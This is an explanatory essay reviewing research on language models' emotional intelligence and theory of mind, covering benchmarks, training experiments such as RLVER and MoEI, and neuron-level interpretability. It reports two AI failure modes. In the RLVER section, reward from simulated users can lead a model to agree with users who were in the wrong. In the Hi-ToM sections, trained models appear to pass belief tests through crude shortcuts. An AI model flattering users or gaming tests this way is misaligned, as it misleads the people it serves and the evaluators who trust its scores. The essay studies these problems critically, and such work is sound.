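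GPT-4o's score rose from 31.8 to 79.9 between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions, the largest difference between two versions of any model on the list, although neither was a reasoning model. Its Arena rating also rose, from 1265 to 1408, so OpenAI had not improved only its social skills. But a model can evidently go from near the bottom of this ranking to the top without extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they examined for style leaned towards structured problem-solving, while the highest scorers mostly put more weight on acknowledging the user's feelings, so a model that reasons well about a user's problem can still score badly if it starts solving it too soon.

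### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested the gap between understanding and response directly. They gave nine models a set of 480 items in English and Chinese, covering three areas:

- Perception: the model picks a speaker's emotion from a list of 62, both when the speaker expresses it openly and when they hide it.
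- Cognition: the model predicts how someone will feel, chooses the best response to an awkward situation, or grades how serious a suicide risk is.
- Interaction: the model replies to an upset user in its own words, and a judge compares its reply with another model's.

The first two areas have set answers. For the third, the judge's decisions contribute to an Elo rating, the type of score that chess federations use to rank players.

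GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 63.0% of the questions with set answers right in Chinese and 53.8% in English. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. But GPT-5's replies to users ranked last of the nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, got 46.9% of the English questions right but had the highest rating for its English replies. GPT-5 won 1.4% of its direct comparisons with Kimi K2 in English, excluding draws.

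Across all nine models, the correlation between the two kinds of score is about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. With so few models, neither differs reliably from zero. Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in language models isn't a single capability, and that how developers shape a model's behaviour matters more than its size.

Their examples suggest what went wrong. In one, a woman cooks a candlelit dinner for her anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. ByteDance's Doubao model pointed out the contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. It may have missed what hurt her most, or noticed and gone straight to advice. We can't tell which from the reply alone, and only the first would be a failure of understanding.

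The breakdown by type of reply points towards a difference in style. In English, GPT-5 ranked last for matching the user's tone and for sounding natural, but second for helping the user manage their emotions. The marking rules may also have hurt its ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, was the judge, and it penalised long replies. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing candidate judges with professional counsellors, and argue that the length penalty corrects such judges' known preference for longer answers. Even so, a model that writes long, structured replies will do badly under these rules however well it understands people.

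Some of the set answers are also open to dispute. In one question, a best man has just seen the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything suspicious about the groom. The keyed answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many sensible people would choose it. On questions about emotions, a model that answers "grievance" where the experts chose "dissatisfaction" also gets no credit. As with human tests of emotional intelligence, the score partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the key.

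The study also does not show that emotional understanding is separate from general capability, because it only compares parts of emotional intelligence with one another and includes no tests of mathematics, code or academic knowledge. Lv and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strongest general-purpose reasoning models at the time, and these two also did best on the questions with set answers, as Paech would have predicted. The pattern held for answering questions about feelings but not for replying to someone who has them.

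*AttuneBench* (2026) moves further from exam-style questions by using real conversations of several turns, in which the participants themselves recorded how they felt. It argues that EQ-Bench correlates so strongly with general reasoning that it may not isolate emotional intelligence, and it objects that most existing tests use invented material, single replies or model-generated labels. Its design removes two of the weak points above, the simulated user and the outside expert's answer key. Participants can still misreport their feelings, and a good conversation can leave someone feeling worse for a while.

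### Do theory-of-mind tests reward shortcuts?

The best-known claim that social skill grows with general capability comes from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who argued in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills. He wrote 40 new false-belief tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. The oldest models solved none, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as a six-year-old child.

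Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that small changes to such stories made the models fail. In one version of the story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn despite the label. GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would expect chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually end, but not to keep track of what the character could see.

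Defenders of the tests can answer the simplest version of this objection by pointing to how Kosinski's tasks were scored. Each task came in eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it passed all eight. A model that always named the label would fail the true-belief versions, and one that chose at random between two answers would pass all eight less than once in 250 attempts. This scoring doesn't rule out subtler shortcuts, though. A model could learn to distinguish the usual true-belief stories from the usual false-belief ones and still fail when the bag is transparent.

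A wrong answer can also understate how well a model understands people. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories in which someone makes a tactless remark, such as insulting curtains that their friend has just bought. GPT-4 did badly when asked whether the speaker knew the curtains were new. Further tests suggested that it had drawn the right inference but avoided committing to something the story never stated. It did much better when asked which explanation was more likely.

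SESI shows something similar. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of errors for most models was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. They then instructed six models to be agreeable or disagreeable. All six scored higher when told to be disagreeable, by between three and about six points. The instruction changed the models' behavior without teaching them anything about people, yet the change in scores was several times larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

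Shortcuts can distort the correlation between social skill and general capability in either direction. If larger models memorise more of their training text, they may do better on both familiar social tests and familiar exams, and the correlation will overstate how closely the skills are related. The correlation will understate this if post-training makes a strong model too polite or too cautious. Researchers can make shortcuts harder to use by writing longer stories with more characters and more nested beliefs. But this also makes the test more demanding in general, so a high correlation with mathematics might then come from the length of the story rather than from reasoning about minds.

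A matched control like Zaitchik's photograph story would help show which, but EQ-Bench, SESI, the Sentient Benchmark and Lv and colleagues' test all lack one.

### What causes the correlation

If researchers fixed these problems and still found a high correlation, it could be because general capability produces social understanding, or because the companies that can afford to train large models also spend heavily on making them pleasant to talk to. Similarly, schools with good exam results often have good orchestras, partly because well-funded schools pay for both, but hiring a better physics teacher won't improve the orchestra.

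Comparing models within one family removes much of this problem. Llama 2 came in three sizes, which Meta trained in much the same way:

| Model | MMLU (Paech) | EQ-Bench | SESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 25.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 | 32.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 51.6 | 49.4 |

The developer's largest model scored twice as high on EQ-Bench as its smallest. Extra spending on social training can't easily explain the difference, so scale itself probably improves whatever EQ-Bench measures. The largest model also scored highest on SESI, though by a smaller margin, and the middle model's dip is small enough to be chance. Three models from one developer are a small sample, but they are better evidence of a causal link than the correlation of 0.97 across many developers' models.

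Post-training also affects EQ-Bench scores. Paech tested two models built on Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The company's own version scored 28.7, and a version from the OpenOrca project scored 44.4. Both had the same size and pretraining, so the difference must come from post-training. But OpenOrca's training may have raised general scores as well, so the improvement may not be specifically social.

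A low correlation is also hard to interpret. The skills may be independent, the test may be noisy, or developers may have made different choices about style. The last of these most likely explains GPT-5's results in Lv and colleagues' study. A developer can change such correlations by choosing what to train for, which matters for anyone who wants to use them to decide which research counts as improving safety.

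Stronger models seem to be better at answering questions about people, and the Llama 2 results suggest that this comes partly from scale. How well a model treats the person it is talking to is much less closely related to its general capability. Most of the clear divergence between social skill and general capability is in how models treat people, and much of it looks like a difference in manner or disposition. The evidence is also getting old, since the newest models in Lv and colleagues' comparison date from 2025 and developers have since released considerably stronger ones.

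## Can training raise social skill while leaving general capability where it was?

GPT-4o rose from near the bottom of the Sentient Benchmark to near the top between August 2024 and March 2025, but OpenAI changed much else about the model in that time. Training a single model only on social material is a cleaner test of selective improvement. Several teams have done this with fairly small models that anyone can download. Some trained a model to comfort people in conversation, and others trained one to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe. Both kinds of training produced large gains, but many of the gains from training on stories disappeared when researchers changed the test.

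### Rewarding a model for improving the user's mood

In the RLVER project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wang and colleagues used the Sentient Benchmark's simulated users, which update a mood score after each reply, to train a model as well as to test it. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. Training repeats four steps:

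1. The software picks one of 500 invented scenarios for the simulated user.
2. The model talks to this user, played by another language model (DeepSeek-V3), for up to ten turns. The conversation ends early if the user's mood falls to zero.
3. The user's final mood, divided by 100, becomes the reward. A conversation that ends with a mood of 60 earns 0.6.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the replies in well-rewarded conversations more likely.

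The fourth step is difficult because a reward of 0.6 may be good with one user and poor with another. Wang and colleagues tried two algorithms that handle this differently. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, then compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If three attempts earn 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, so GRPO makes the replies in the third attempt more likely and those in the first less likely.

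They also trained two versions with each algorithm. The "thinking" version had to write out private reasoning about how to respond before each reply, and got no reward if it left this out. The other version replied directly. To see what the training did to general capability, they ran tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench) and following precise instructions, such as writing more than 400 words (IFEval):

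| Version | Sentient | Casual chat | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The best version gained 66 points on the Sentient Benchmark, which put it level with GPT-4o. Training reduced the share of its conversations that ended with the user's mood below 10 from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score fell by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. All four trained versions did slightly worse than the original at mathematics, so training may have lowered the score by a point or two. But all four did better at programming, by up to 6.6 points. Practice at comforting people is unlikely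 to teach a model to code, so much of the change in the mathematics and programming scores is probably noise.

If the Sentient score measures social skill, this is a striking case of selective improvement. The main doubt is whether it does. Although the 100 test scenarios were new to the model, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. Over hundreds of training steps, the model probably gained some social skill, but it may also have learned replies that please DeepSeek-V3 and would do little for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues had shown that the score agrees fairly well with other measures of empathy, but they tested models that had presumably never trained to raise it.

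The casual conversations are a partial check, because they contained no emotional problem and the model hadn't practised them. The best version gained 24 points there, a little over a third of its gain on emotional support. GPT-4o scored about 80 on both, so the trained model had caught up with it only in the kind of conversation it had practised. Wang and colleagues also built more reserved simulated users, who accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. The best version still scored 59.6 with them, so it had learned more than how to satisfy an easy partner. But these users came from the same simulation framework, and a language model supplied all the mood scores.

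It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects better understanding. On a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy), the model moved from near the bottom to about +4. It praised users more and restated their feelings more often. These are largely changes of manner, which a developer might get more easily with a good instruction. But the model also seems to have learned when advice would be welcome. Early in training, its advice lowered the user's mood by about four points on average. By the end, the best version rarely gave advice, but its advice raised the user's mood.

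Learning what users want can conflict with helping them. In about one in eight of the training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the model to agree. The model can earn a high reward by agreeing, even when the user was at fault. None of the three general tests would detect a growing tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Other experiments in training models for warmth have found this kind of damage.

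### Keeping emotional training in a separate module

RLVER barely changed the model's mathematics and coding ability, even though it included no special protection for them. An earlier project led to a much larger loss. For *Both Matter*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) took about 268,000 training examples from 88 existing datasets on recognising emotions, explaining their causes and responding to them. When they retrained all the parameters of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat on these examples, its score on MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge, fell from 47.0 to 24.3, about what blind guessing would give.

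Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens after many kinds of narrow training, so it doesn't show that emotional skill and academic knowledge compete. Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid it by storing the new skill in separate parameters. They built on a method called LoRA. A layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix of parameters *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

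output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together can have as few as 32,768.

Their own method, MoEI, uses eight of these add-ons and a small "router" that decides how strongly to apply each one to a given input:

output = *Wx* + β₁*B*₁*A*₁*x* + … + β₈*B*₈*A*₈*x*

For emotional inputs, the router learns whichever weights β work best. Zhao and colleagues also showed it 5,000 general examples and trained it to bring all eight weights close to zero on those. When the weights are zero, only *Wx* is left, which is what the original model would have computed. The results for LLaMA-2-Chat were:

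| Training method | Recognising emotion | Understanding emotion | Academic knowledge | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 33.6 |
| All parameters | 46.3 | 45.0 | 24.3 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 74.6 | 65.8 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| MoEI | 76.9 | 68.9 | 46.2 | 35.6 |

MoEI raised the emotional scores the most and left the general scores about the same. The router was essential to this. Without the training on general examples, the general reasoning score fell to 15.5. Mixing general examples into ordinary training did not prevent losses in the general scores.

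This shows that a developer can improve skills selectively, but not that the skills are naturally separate. MoEI would protect academic knowledge just as well if the add-ons were for French or chess, because it switches them off for most general inputs. The emotional gains are also somewhat doubtful. The questions behind the emotional scores in the table were new to the model but came from the same datasets as its training examples, and the original model's 19.8 may partly reflect unfamiliarity with those datasets' labels. For replies to upset users, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the wording matched a reference reply, which is a poor guide to whether the reply would help.

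### Training on stories about beliefs

Questions about beliefs have definite answers, so a computer can mark them without a simulated user, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 such questions. Most came from a program that generates stories in the style of Hi-ToM, a test in which five characters move an object and leave the room at different times. Questions run from zeroth-order (where is the tomato?) to fourth-order (where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is?). A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and another point depended on the reply's format. Lu and colleagues held out the fourth-order questions for testing.

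Their best 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.7% to 84.5% on Hi-ToM, ahead of GPT-4o's 69.0%, and from 17.8% to 94.5% on the fourth-order questions, which it had not practised. It also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, a separate set of stories about moved objects. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed, from 91.1% to 90.8%. This again appears to be selective improvement, in a skill that doesn't depend on warmth or manner.

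Lu and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers. The model did equally well on Hi-ToM (86.5%), but its mathematics score dropped close to zero. The training answers contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned to answer without reasoning, which is disastrous in mathematics. If so, it might have kept the underlying mathematical ability. Whether an improvement is selective evidently depends on the training method as well as the target skill.

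The smallest model's results give reason to doubt that the belief scores measure reasoning about beliefs. With only 0.5 billion parameters, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%. The prompt included a marked space for reasoning, filled with the placeholder words "reasoning process here". In one example in the paper, the model copied the placeholder as its entire reasoning and then gave its answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy nearly doubled. Most people would struggle to work through four nested beliefs on paper, so a very small model that answers such questions correctly without showing any reasoning is probably using an easier method.

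Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested how far such training carries over. They made seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that RLVER used, by training it on every combination of three datasets: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM (in which a program searches for story structures that models find difficult) and FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave). They then tested all seven on these datasets and on tasks that none of them had practised. Four of the seven are enough to show the pattern:

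| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model did very well on whatever it had practised and no better than before on almost everything else. None of them trained on OpenToM, a set of more natural stories written by a language model. All seven versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on it, against 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. The last column uses the same conversations as FANToM, but asks the model to list which characters know a fact, whereas the training questions had two possible answers. Someone who could follow who knows what in a conversation would be able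 to answer both kinds of question, but the model that scored 91.5% on the two-answer questions did slightly worse than the untrained model at listing the characters.

Sarangi and Salam did not test mathematics or general knowledge, but whether training affected either one hardly matters if the improvement doesn't extend to other questions about beliefs.

### Why harder questions became easier

Before training, Sarangi and Salam's model did best on first-order questions (65.8% correct) and much worse on fourth-order ones (34.2%). After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, it got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on.

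These scores are the reverse of what we would expect from a model that works through what each character believes. Suppose a fourth-order question took four steps, each about as hard as a first-order question. A model that got each step right 73.3% of the time would get all four right about 29% of the time (0.733⁴). The steps may not be independent, and one error can cancel another, but adjusting for this would not raise 29% to 94%.

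A simplified version of one of the stories shows what might be happening. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. Mila then moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves. The others leave one by one, and some of them move the tomato again. Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is? The answer is the red envelope, because Ella left while it was there and the others all saw her go. In a story like this, the answer is always where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left, however many "thinks" the question contains.

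A model could do well on the fourth-order questions with an even cruder rule. It could ignore the question and say where the object was when the first person left the room. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters. If the names are random, the first person to leave is among them 80% of the time, so the rule is right at least that often. A first-order question names only one character, so the rule is right about 20% of the time, plus some cases in which nobody moved the object between the first person's exit and the named character's.

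Sarangi and Salam happened to train one model on fourth-order questions alone, and its scores look very much like this:

| Question | Crude rule, at least | Trained on fourth-order only | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 20% | 35.0% | 65.8% |
| Second-order | 40% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Third-order | 60% | 73.3% | 29.2% |
| Fourth-order | 80% | 85.8% | 34.2% |

This doesn't prove that the model used the rule, and some Hi-ToM stories are more complicated, with several scenes and with characters passing on information. But a model that had learned to reason about four people's beliefs probably wouldn't lose nearly half its accuracy on questions about one person's.

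Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked systematically for such rules in eight popular theory-of-mind datasets. They asked a language model to propose shortcuts, turned each into a simple program, and checked whether it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for giveaways in the wording, such as correct answers that tend to be longer. Four datasets had serious shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, naming the place where the object was when a particular character left gave 95% accuracy overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

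The four were Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. They include every test that Lu and colleagues or Sarangi and Salam used for training, as well as the one on which Lu and colleagues' gains had seemed to carry over to a new test, ToMi. Lu and colleagues had themselves concluded that models may be able to solve such tests without simulating anyone's mental states.

A rule about who left first correctly predicts what people believe when they can learn things only by being in the room. It fails when someone peeks through the window, as Sally does in one version of the Sally and Anne story. A model that relies on the rule would wrongly predict that she will look in the basket.

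### Training on questions without shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues repeated the training on datasets that had passed their check. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on OpenToM, with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, raised its score on new OpenToM questions from 46.4% to 89.1%. A model of this size can therefore be trained to do well on OpenToM, although none of Sarangi and Salam's versions had improved on it.

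The gains also held up better when the questions changed:

- A model trained only on first-order OpenToM questions went from 45.7% to 74.3% on second-order ones. Supervised training reached only 65.3%.
- When the researchers altered a detail that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points. After supervised training it fell by 17.
- A model trained on OpenToM's stories went from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a test based on conversations. Supervised training lowered this score to 56.8%.

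The last of these results comes closest to a new test of the same general skill, and the gain is only 2.9 points. The same model gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but that dataset also has shortcuts. A model trained on ExploreToM itself scored 94.3% on that dataset but dropped from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Training without shortcuts prevented losses on other tests and raised those scores slightly.

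*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reported wider transfer from less material. Experts wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks, with traps for a model that only matches words. A question from ToMBench, an older public test that Wu and colleagues also used, has such a trap. A robot lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, and the question is what it might be imitating when it spins. A model that matches "spin" to "dancer" or "planet" gets it wrong, because the robot can't know about either.

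Wu and colleagues used 700 of the experts' 800 questions to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They rewarded correct answers, but also rewarded reasoning that went from noticing cues, to interpreting them, to working out the characters' goals, to choosing an answer. GPT-4o checked whether the reasoning followed this order, a specially trained model checked whether it fitted the story, and a further reward discouraged rambling. They then tested the models on six datasets that had played no part in training. The 8-billion-parameter model's results were:

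| Test | Main subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Predicting behaviour from what people know | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| MotiveBench | Motives | 68.8 | 87.6 |
| Hi-ToM | Nested beliefs | 55.0 | 70.8 |
| EmoBench | Emotions | 59.2 | 70.1 |
| TactfulToM | White lies | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQA | Social common sense | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Gains on this many unfamiliar tests are hard to explain by a single shortcut, but some are less impressive than they look. The untrained model scored 79.3 on MotiveBench with its extended reasoning switched off, so over half of the gain there only made up for a handicap. Hi-ToM has its own shortcut. The training and all six tests were multiple-choice, so a model that got better at weighing options in general would improve on all of them. Still, the gains on emotions and on predicting behaviour are large, and the flat result on SocialIQA suggests that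 the training did not raise all multiple-choice scores equally.

The questions contributed more to the improvement than the elaborate rewards did. The model's average score on eight tests rose from 58.8 to 70.0 when Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, and to 72.7 with the full set of rewards. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from practice on difficult questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts, which any developer could write.

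### A new skill, a hidden skill or a narrow pattern

When a model's social score rises after training, it may have acquired a new skill, started to use a skill it already had, or learned a pattern that works only on the test. More than one of these can happen at once. For example, a model might learn a shortcut for one type of question and reason properly about another.

Narrow patterns explain the Hi-ToM results well. They explain the results of Zhong and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues much less well, because those gains held up under at least some changes of material. RLVER falls somewhere in between, because its model did better with unfamiliar kinds of users, but the same simulator produced every user.

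Hidden skill is a strong explanation for the gains that did carry over. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward unless the model succeeds at least occasionally. In RLVER, for example, the version that replied directly reached a Sentient score of 61.7 after training with ordinary users, but only 19.8 after training with reserved ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model has too little to learn from when users rarely respond well.

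The amount of training was also small. The models had already been pretrained on a vast amount of fiction, advice and argument, so 500 scenarios or 700 questions could add little to what they had learned about people. That much training could plausibly get a model to use what it had already learned.

Sometimes the skill appears without training. When Sarangi and Salam asked their untrained model to reason step by step, its score on the FANToM lists rose from 29.6% to 43.0%, a bigger improvement than any of their training produced on that task. Wu and colleagues found that o3, which they hadn't trained, scored 76.4% on SimpleToM and 96.7% on a variant that brought in the characters' mental states. o3 could evidently make the predictions, but didn't always take into account what the characters knew. Training may have raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same test to 96.8% by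 teaching it to do so every time.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion about models that had been through large-scale reasoning training. These models coped better when the researchers reworded or altered a theory-of-mind task. De Haan and colleagues think this is more likely to come from finding the right solution more reliably than from a new form of reasoning about minds.

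The main evidence for a new skill is Zhong and colleagues' second-order result. Working out what one person thinks another person believes takes more than working out what one person believes, and their model improved at it without being trained on it. But the model answered 45.7% of those questions correctly before training, so it may have been combining steps that it could already do. Running the untrained model a hundred times on each question would test this directly. If the trained model solves questions that the untrained model never got right, that would be evidence of a new skill. Otherwise, training has made an existing skill more reliable.

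Whether training adds a new skill or brings out a hidden one may not matter much to users, because a chatbot that now notices when someone is upset is more useful either way. It matters to developers because training can bring out only what pretraining supplied, and larger models have more to bring out. After the same training on OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached 83.0% and their 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.1%. So developers can probably improve a model's social skill somewhat without raising its general capability, but how much may depend on how capable the model already is.

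None of these experiments yet makes a complete case for selective improvement. For that, a single model would have to improve on a range of independent social tests while its scores on general tests stayed stable. RLVER and MoEI checked general capability thoroughly enough, but RLVER tested social skill on the simulator it had trained with, and MoEI's social tests, apart from EQ-Bench, used the same datasets as its training. Lu and colleagues checked mathematics, but trained on stories with shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have the best evidence of real social gains, but their main results don't include mathematics or general knowledge. Running both independent social tests and general tests on one model would not be difficult. General scores would probably hold up, at least with reinforcement learning, because RLVER had only a small effect on mathematics and code, and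 supervised training caused the serious damage in both Lu and colleagues' work and MoEI's comparisons.

Repeating the experiments with bigger models and real people would also help. The trained models described here had at most 13 billion parameters. The strongest current models may have less untapped skill for training to bring out, or may already show more of their skill without it. Formulaic replies would work less well on human users than on DeepSeek-V3.

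Practice at comforting people seems to do little for a model's mathematics, but de Haan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning training, which developers mostly do with mathematics and code, makes models more reliable at theory of mind. Developers may therefore increase a model's social skill through other training, even if they never train for it directly.

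## Does a language model use separate parts for social reasoning?

If practice at mathematics and code makes a model more reliable at theory of mind, the same parts of the network may be doing both jobs. Test scores can't show whether they are, but researchers can read and change any number inside an open model, so they can search for parts that matter for social reasoning and little else, much as neuroscientists found a theory-of-mind network in the brain. Two such searches seem to contradict each other. One found that social and formal reasoning rely on largely different neurons. In the other, disabling a tiny number of parameters sharply lowered theory-of-mind scores, but also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text.

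### Tracing an answer back to neurons

Each layer of a language model has two main steps. The attention step lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The feed-forward step contains units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every token. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, has about 2.5 million neurons.

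Attribution patching estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer. It starts with two prompts that differ as little as possible:

- "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?"
- "Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel?"

The model should answer "joyful" to the first and "sad" to the second. Suppose a researcher runs the first prompt but overwrites one neuron's activation with the value it had on the second. If "joyful" then loses ground to "sad", the neuron was carrying some of the information that Ali had won. Testing every neuron this way would take millions of runs, so attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

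attribution of neuron *i* = (*z*ᵢ on "won" − *z*ᵢ on "lost") × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, and *L* is the model's score for "joyful" minus its score for "sad". The last term, the gradient, is how much *L* would change if the activation rose slightly, per unit of the rise. Three invented neurons show how this works:

| Neuron | Activation on "won" | Activation on "lost" | Gradient | Attribution |
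|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. Neuron B responds to the difference, but nothing later in the network uses its response. Neuron C affects the answer but responds the same way to both prompts. It might detect that the question is about a feeling, for example. The model may well need neuron C to answer at all, yet its attribution is zero. Attribution patching therefore finds the neurons that both respond to the difference and affect the answer, which may be only some of the neurons the task requires.

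### Different neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 46 tasks and six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Twenty tasks covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), eight covered language, and nine covered reasoning about physical objects. The other nine were social and covered emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms. In one social task, Ali either gives orders to Wei or takes orders from him, and the model has to identify the boss.

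For each task, the researchers added up every neuron's attribution over hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They then measured how much the lists for any two tasks had in common:

overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on at least one list

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two social tasks with the average same-domain overlap would share about 457 of them, and a social task and an arithmetic task with the average cross-domain overlap would share about 117. Two lists of 2,000 neurons drawn at random from a model with 2 million would share about two. So tasks in different domains use mostly different neurons, but they still share far more than chance would produce.

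The researchers also checked whether the neurons affect what the model does. They took one task's top neurons and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced their activations with the values from that second task's alternative prompt. The loss of accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Source of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
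|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The expected pattern appears in every domain, but least clearly in social reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, a quarter of the corresponding drop in formal reasoning. Disabling neurons from the other three domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much. When Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels at random, gaps as large as these two appeared about 7% and 15% of the time, so neither is statistically significant. The difference in neuron overlap is statistically significant, with two social tasks sharing 8.6% of their neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for a social task and a non-social one.

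The weaker result may partly be because the social tasks have less in common. A model may need different knowledge to work out that someone who lost a competition is sad, that someone who gives orders is the boss, and that letting a colleague take the blame is immoral. Navarro's results in people similarly suggested that theory of mind is several related skills. If so, a developer who found the neurons for one social skill would not have found the neurons for all of them.

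### Could the pattern come from the vocabulary?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social prompts mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention candles, knives and bathtubs. A model might seem to have neurons for social reasoning when those neurons only respond to words about people.

To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 handles the vocabulary but can't do most of the reasoning. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but only 9% of the time on social ones. Guessing each answer independently would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-2 did worse than that on social tasks because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. In GPT-2, the method separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning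 from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on a model being able to do the tasks.

GPT-2 is an imperfect control, though. If a model's answer hardly changes between "won" and "lost", there is little difference for attribution patching to trace, so the method might miss separate parts even if they existed. A large model trained just enough to do half the tasks would make a better comparison.

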